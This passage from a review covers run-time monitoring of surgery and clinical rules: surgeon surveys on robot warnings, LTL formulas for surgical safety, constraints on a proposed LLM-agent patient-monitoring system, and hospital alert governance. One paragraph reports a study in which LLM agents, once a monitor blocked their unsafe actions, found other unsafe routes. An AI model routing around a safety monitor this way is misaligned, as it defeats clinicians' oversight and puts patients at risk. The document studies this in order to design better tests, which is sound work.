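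In a follow-up study, *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2025) asked 32 surgeons which of eleven events deserved a warning. Excessive force on tissue was the most common choice, at 81%, and only 34% chose an instrument moving out of view. The team nevertheless tested the out-of-view event, because the robot's manufacturer doesn't give researchers access to its sensors and the other events are harder to recognise on video.

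The test ran for 15 minutes during a real operation for stomach cancer, and the surgeon received no warnings. An image model identified the four instruments, and a monitor checked that all of them were always in view. The system was fast enough. Processing each video frame took at most 36 of the available 40 milliseconds, including at most 6.1 for checking the rule.

The monitor reported frequent violations. The image model caused some of them, but the rule itself probably caused more. A human expert found the forceps in only 11 of 30 sampled frames. Because the rule required all four instruments to be in view, the monitor would have reported a violation in at least 19 of those frames even with a perfect image model. Surgeons change instruments during an operation, so the rule should cover only those in use. Omitting that condition resembles contextual loss, although people wrote this rule.

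The same paper gives a formula against leaving gauze in the patient, which simplifies to

G ¬(suturing ∧ gauze)

This forbids all stitching while gauze is present. The event in the survey was material left behind at the end of the procedure, but surgeons also stitch partway through, for instance to join the remaining oesophagus to the stomach.

In both papers, the researchers write the formulas and surgeons advise on what to monitor. Neither paper describes a surgeon approving a finished formula. The team plans to show the warnings to observing surgeons, who will rate how useful they are. These ratings should reveal false alarms more readily than missed warnings. The team also plans to learn limits from recordings of operations, possibly separate ones for each surgeon. A learned limit has no source sentence to check it against, so a reviewer could judge it only by the warnings it produces.

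### Safety rules for language-model agents

In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026) propose using six agents (language models that can call outside tools) to follow heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation. The agents would estimate risks, watch for deterioration and help allocate beds. The team has not used the system on patients, and the paper's example scenarios did not come from working software.

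The design has four safety constraints, which the surrounding software enforces whatever the model concludes:

- An agent cannot change a patient's care without a clinician's digital signature.
- An agent cannot use a tool outside its fixed list.
- The system keeps a permanent log of every step.
- If an agent fails, simple fixed rules take over.

Pylarinou and colleagues describe the framework as formally specified but state these constraints in English. The first could be written in LTL as (¬change) W sign, which has the same form as the gallbladder rule, but an agent could then make any number of changes after one signature. Each proposed change therefore needs its own pair of symbols, as in (¬change₁) W sign₁.

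Formalising the constraints would also expose a conflict. The first constraint requires a signature for writing an observation to the patient's record, but Pylarinou and colleagues say elsewhere that logging a routine observation of a stable patient needs no human confirmation. The monitoring agent works in cycles of five to ten minutes, so if every cycle needs a signature, clinicians would have to sign 144 to 288 times a day for each patient, probably without reading much of what they signed. If routine observations are exempt, the first constraint is false as written.

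The four constraints limit the software but don't define good care. The medical content is in a set of thresholds. For example, the fixed rules take over when the mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 30 seconds. The paper gives a basis for each threshold, such as anaesthetists' crisis criteria or the team's own patient data. Hospitals can adjust all of them. Clinicians sign the agents' actions but not the rules, and the paper doesn't name anyone who has to approve a change to a threshold.

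Agents may still fail to complete tasks safely when a monitor refuses most of their unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies, mostly from outside medicine. In one of them, a monitor blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review rates the certainty of most of its main claims as very low. Still, Pylarinou and colleagues' agents may also try something else after a refusal, so a test should count safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

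| | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchini and colleagues | a clinician writes the pathway; the method of translation is open | "clinical governance", with no named role | a worked example |
| Gogoladze and colleagues | researchers, with advice from surgeons | no approval step | 15 minutes of surgery, without warnings |
| Pylarinou and colleagues | the designers | no named role; clinicians sign individual actions | written scenarios |

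### Approval, sources, tests and versions

Hospitals already run thousands of simpler rules in their alert software, and their experience suggests what a formal monitor would need.

Someone with clinical authority should sign off on each rule. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (2023) describes a procedure in which pharmacists drafted the rules, then the clinical pharmacy team and a committee that included physicians and pharmacologists validated them, including what triggers each rule and how critical it is. Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Development of computable guidelines*, add that a specialist in health informatics should review both the written guideline and its computable form. Signing off on an English summary is not enough, because a doctor who approves "keep the pressure in the target range" has not approved a specific limit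 of 160. The approval form should show the limits, the units and the rule's verdicts on a few sample readings. A long formula may need approval part by part.

Each formula also needs a link to its source sentence. Chehab and colleagues want every recommendation to have its own label and be traceable to its evidence. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* (2025) distinguishes four levels: the published text, a flow chart, structured code, and the rule that runs in a hospital's system. A number can change between one level and the next, so the link should pass through all four. It would help to keep intermediate results that people can inspect, as the pipeline that Gupta and colleagues used for cancer guidelines does.

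In Franchini and colleagues' design, an alert already identifies the part of the formula that failed. Adding a link to the guideline sentence and its heading would let a nurse see quickly why a false alarm sounded. The link wouldn't help with the limit of 160, because there would be no alert to trace.

Tests on past cases have to catch silent errors. Old records with readings between 141 and 160 would expose the wrong limit if someone had marked which readings needed attention. The tests also need enough cases. Pylarinou and colleagues plan to replay the records of 94 patients. Even if all 94 had deteriorated and the system had missed none of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

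A hospital can also run new rules on live data without showing the alerts to staff. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (2020) reports a four-week test of this kind at three emergency care sites. The alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits, so the team knew how often the alerts would interrupt staff before anyone saw them.

The tests should cover the lists that define a formula's symbols. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults, including both false and missing alerts. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included some by which the drug doesn't act on the whole body. For example, if eye drops count as treatment with a drug, the program may not alert anyone that the patient still needs the tablets, even though its formula is right.

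When a guideline changes, the rules have to change too. Chehab and colleagues recommend matching each version of the guideline's text to a version of the code. Franchini and colleagues' robot receives its formulas at the start of a session, so if the upper limit drops from 140 to 130 mid-session, a reading of 135 still scores +5 until the next session, when it scores −5. The log therefore has to record which version of the rules produced each score.

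Version control won't catch every problem, because a rule can go wrong without being edited. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding one alert about infection precautions far more often. Technical reviewers found no error in its logic and no recent edit, but the hospitals had just ended universal masking, and the alert no longer fitted what staff were doing.

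### The cost of review

Chehab and colleagues say that turning guidelines into code takes significant time, expertise and money. The Mayo Clinic, for example, had about 1,500 different alerts that interrupt staff. A core team of five met every two weeks and could call on a panel of more than thirty experts. The panel concentrated on the alerts that staff overrode most, and the team investigated one alert in depth. If two clinicians each spent just 15 minutes on every alert, the review would take 750 hours in total, and part of it would have to be repeated after each guideline update.

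A language model would make rules easier to write, but people would still have to read them, and there would probably be more of them. A translator that abstains on difficult sentences produces fewer wrong rules but leaves staff to translate those sentences themselves.

Starting a review with the alerts that staff override most often would save time. At the Mayo Clinic, eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode them about 95% of the time. But this method finds only rules that fire. A monitor with the incorrect limit of 160 would interrupt nurses less often than the correct one, so it would look better in such a review.

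Clinicians may accept more false alarms when the danger is greater. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said that "for things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable". A hospital that can't review every rule should therefore start with those that could do the most harm if they failed to trigger an alert, even if nobody has complained about them.
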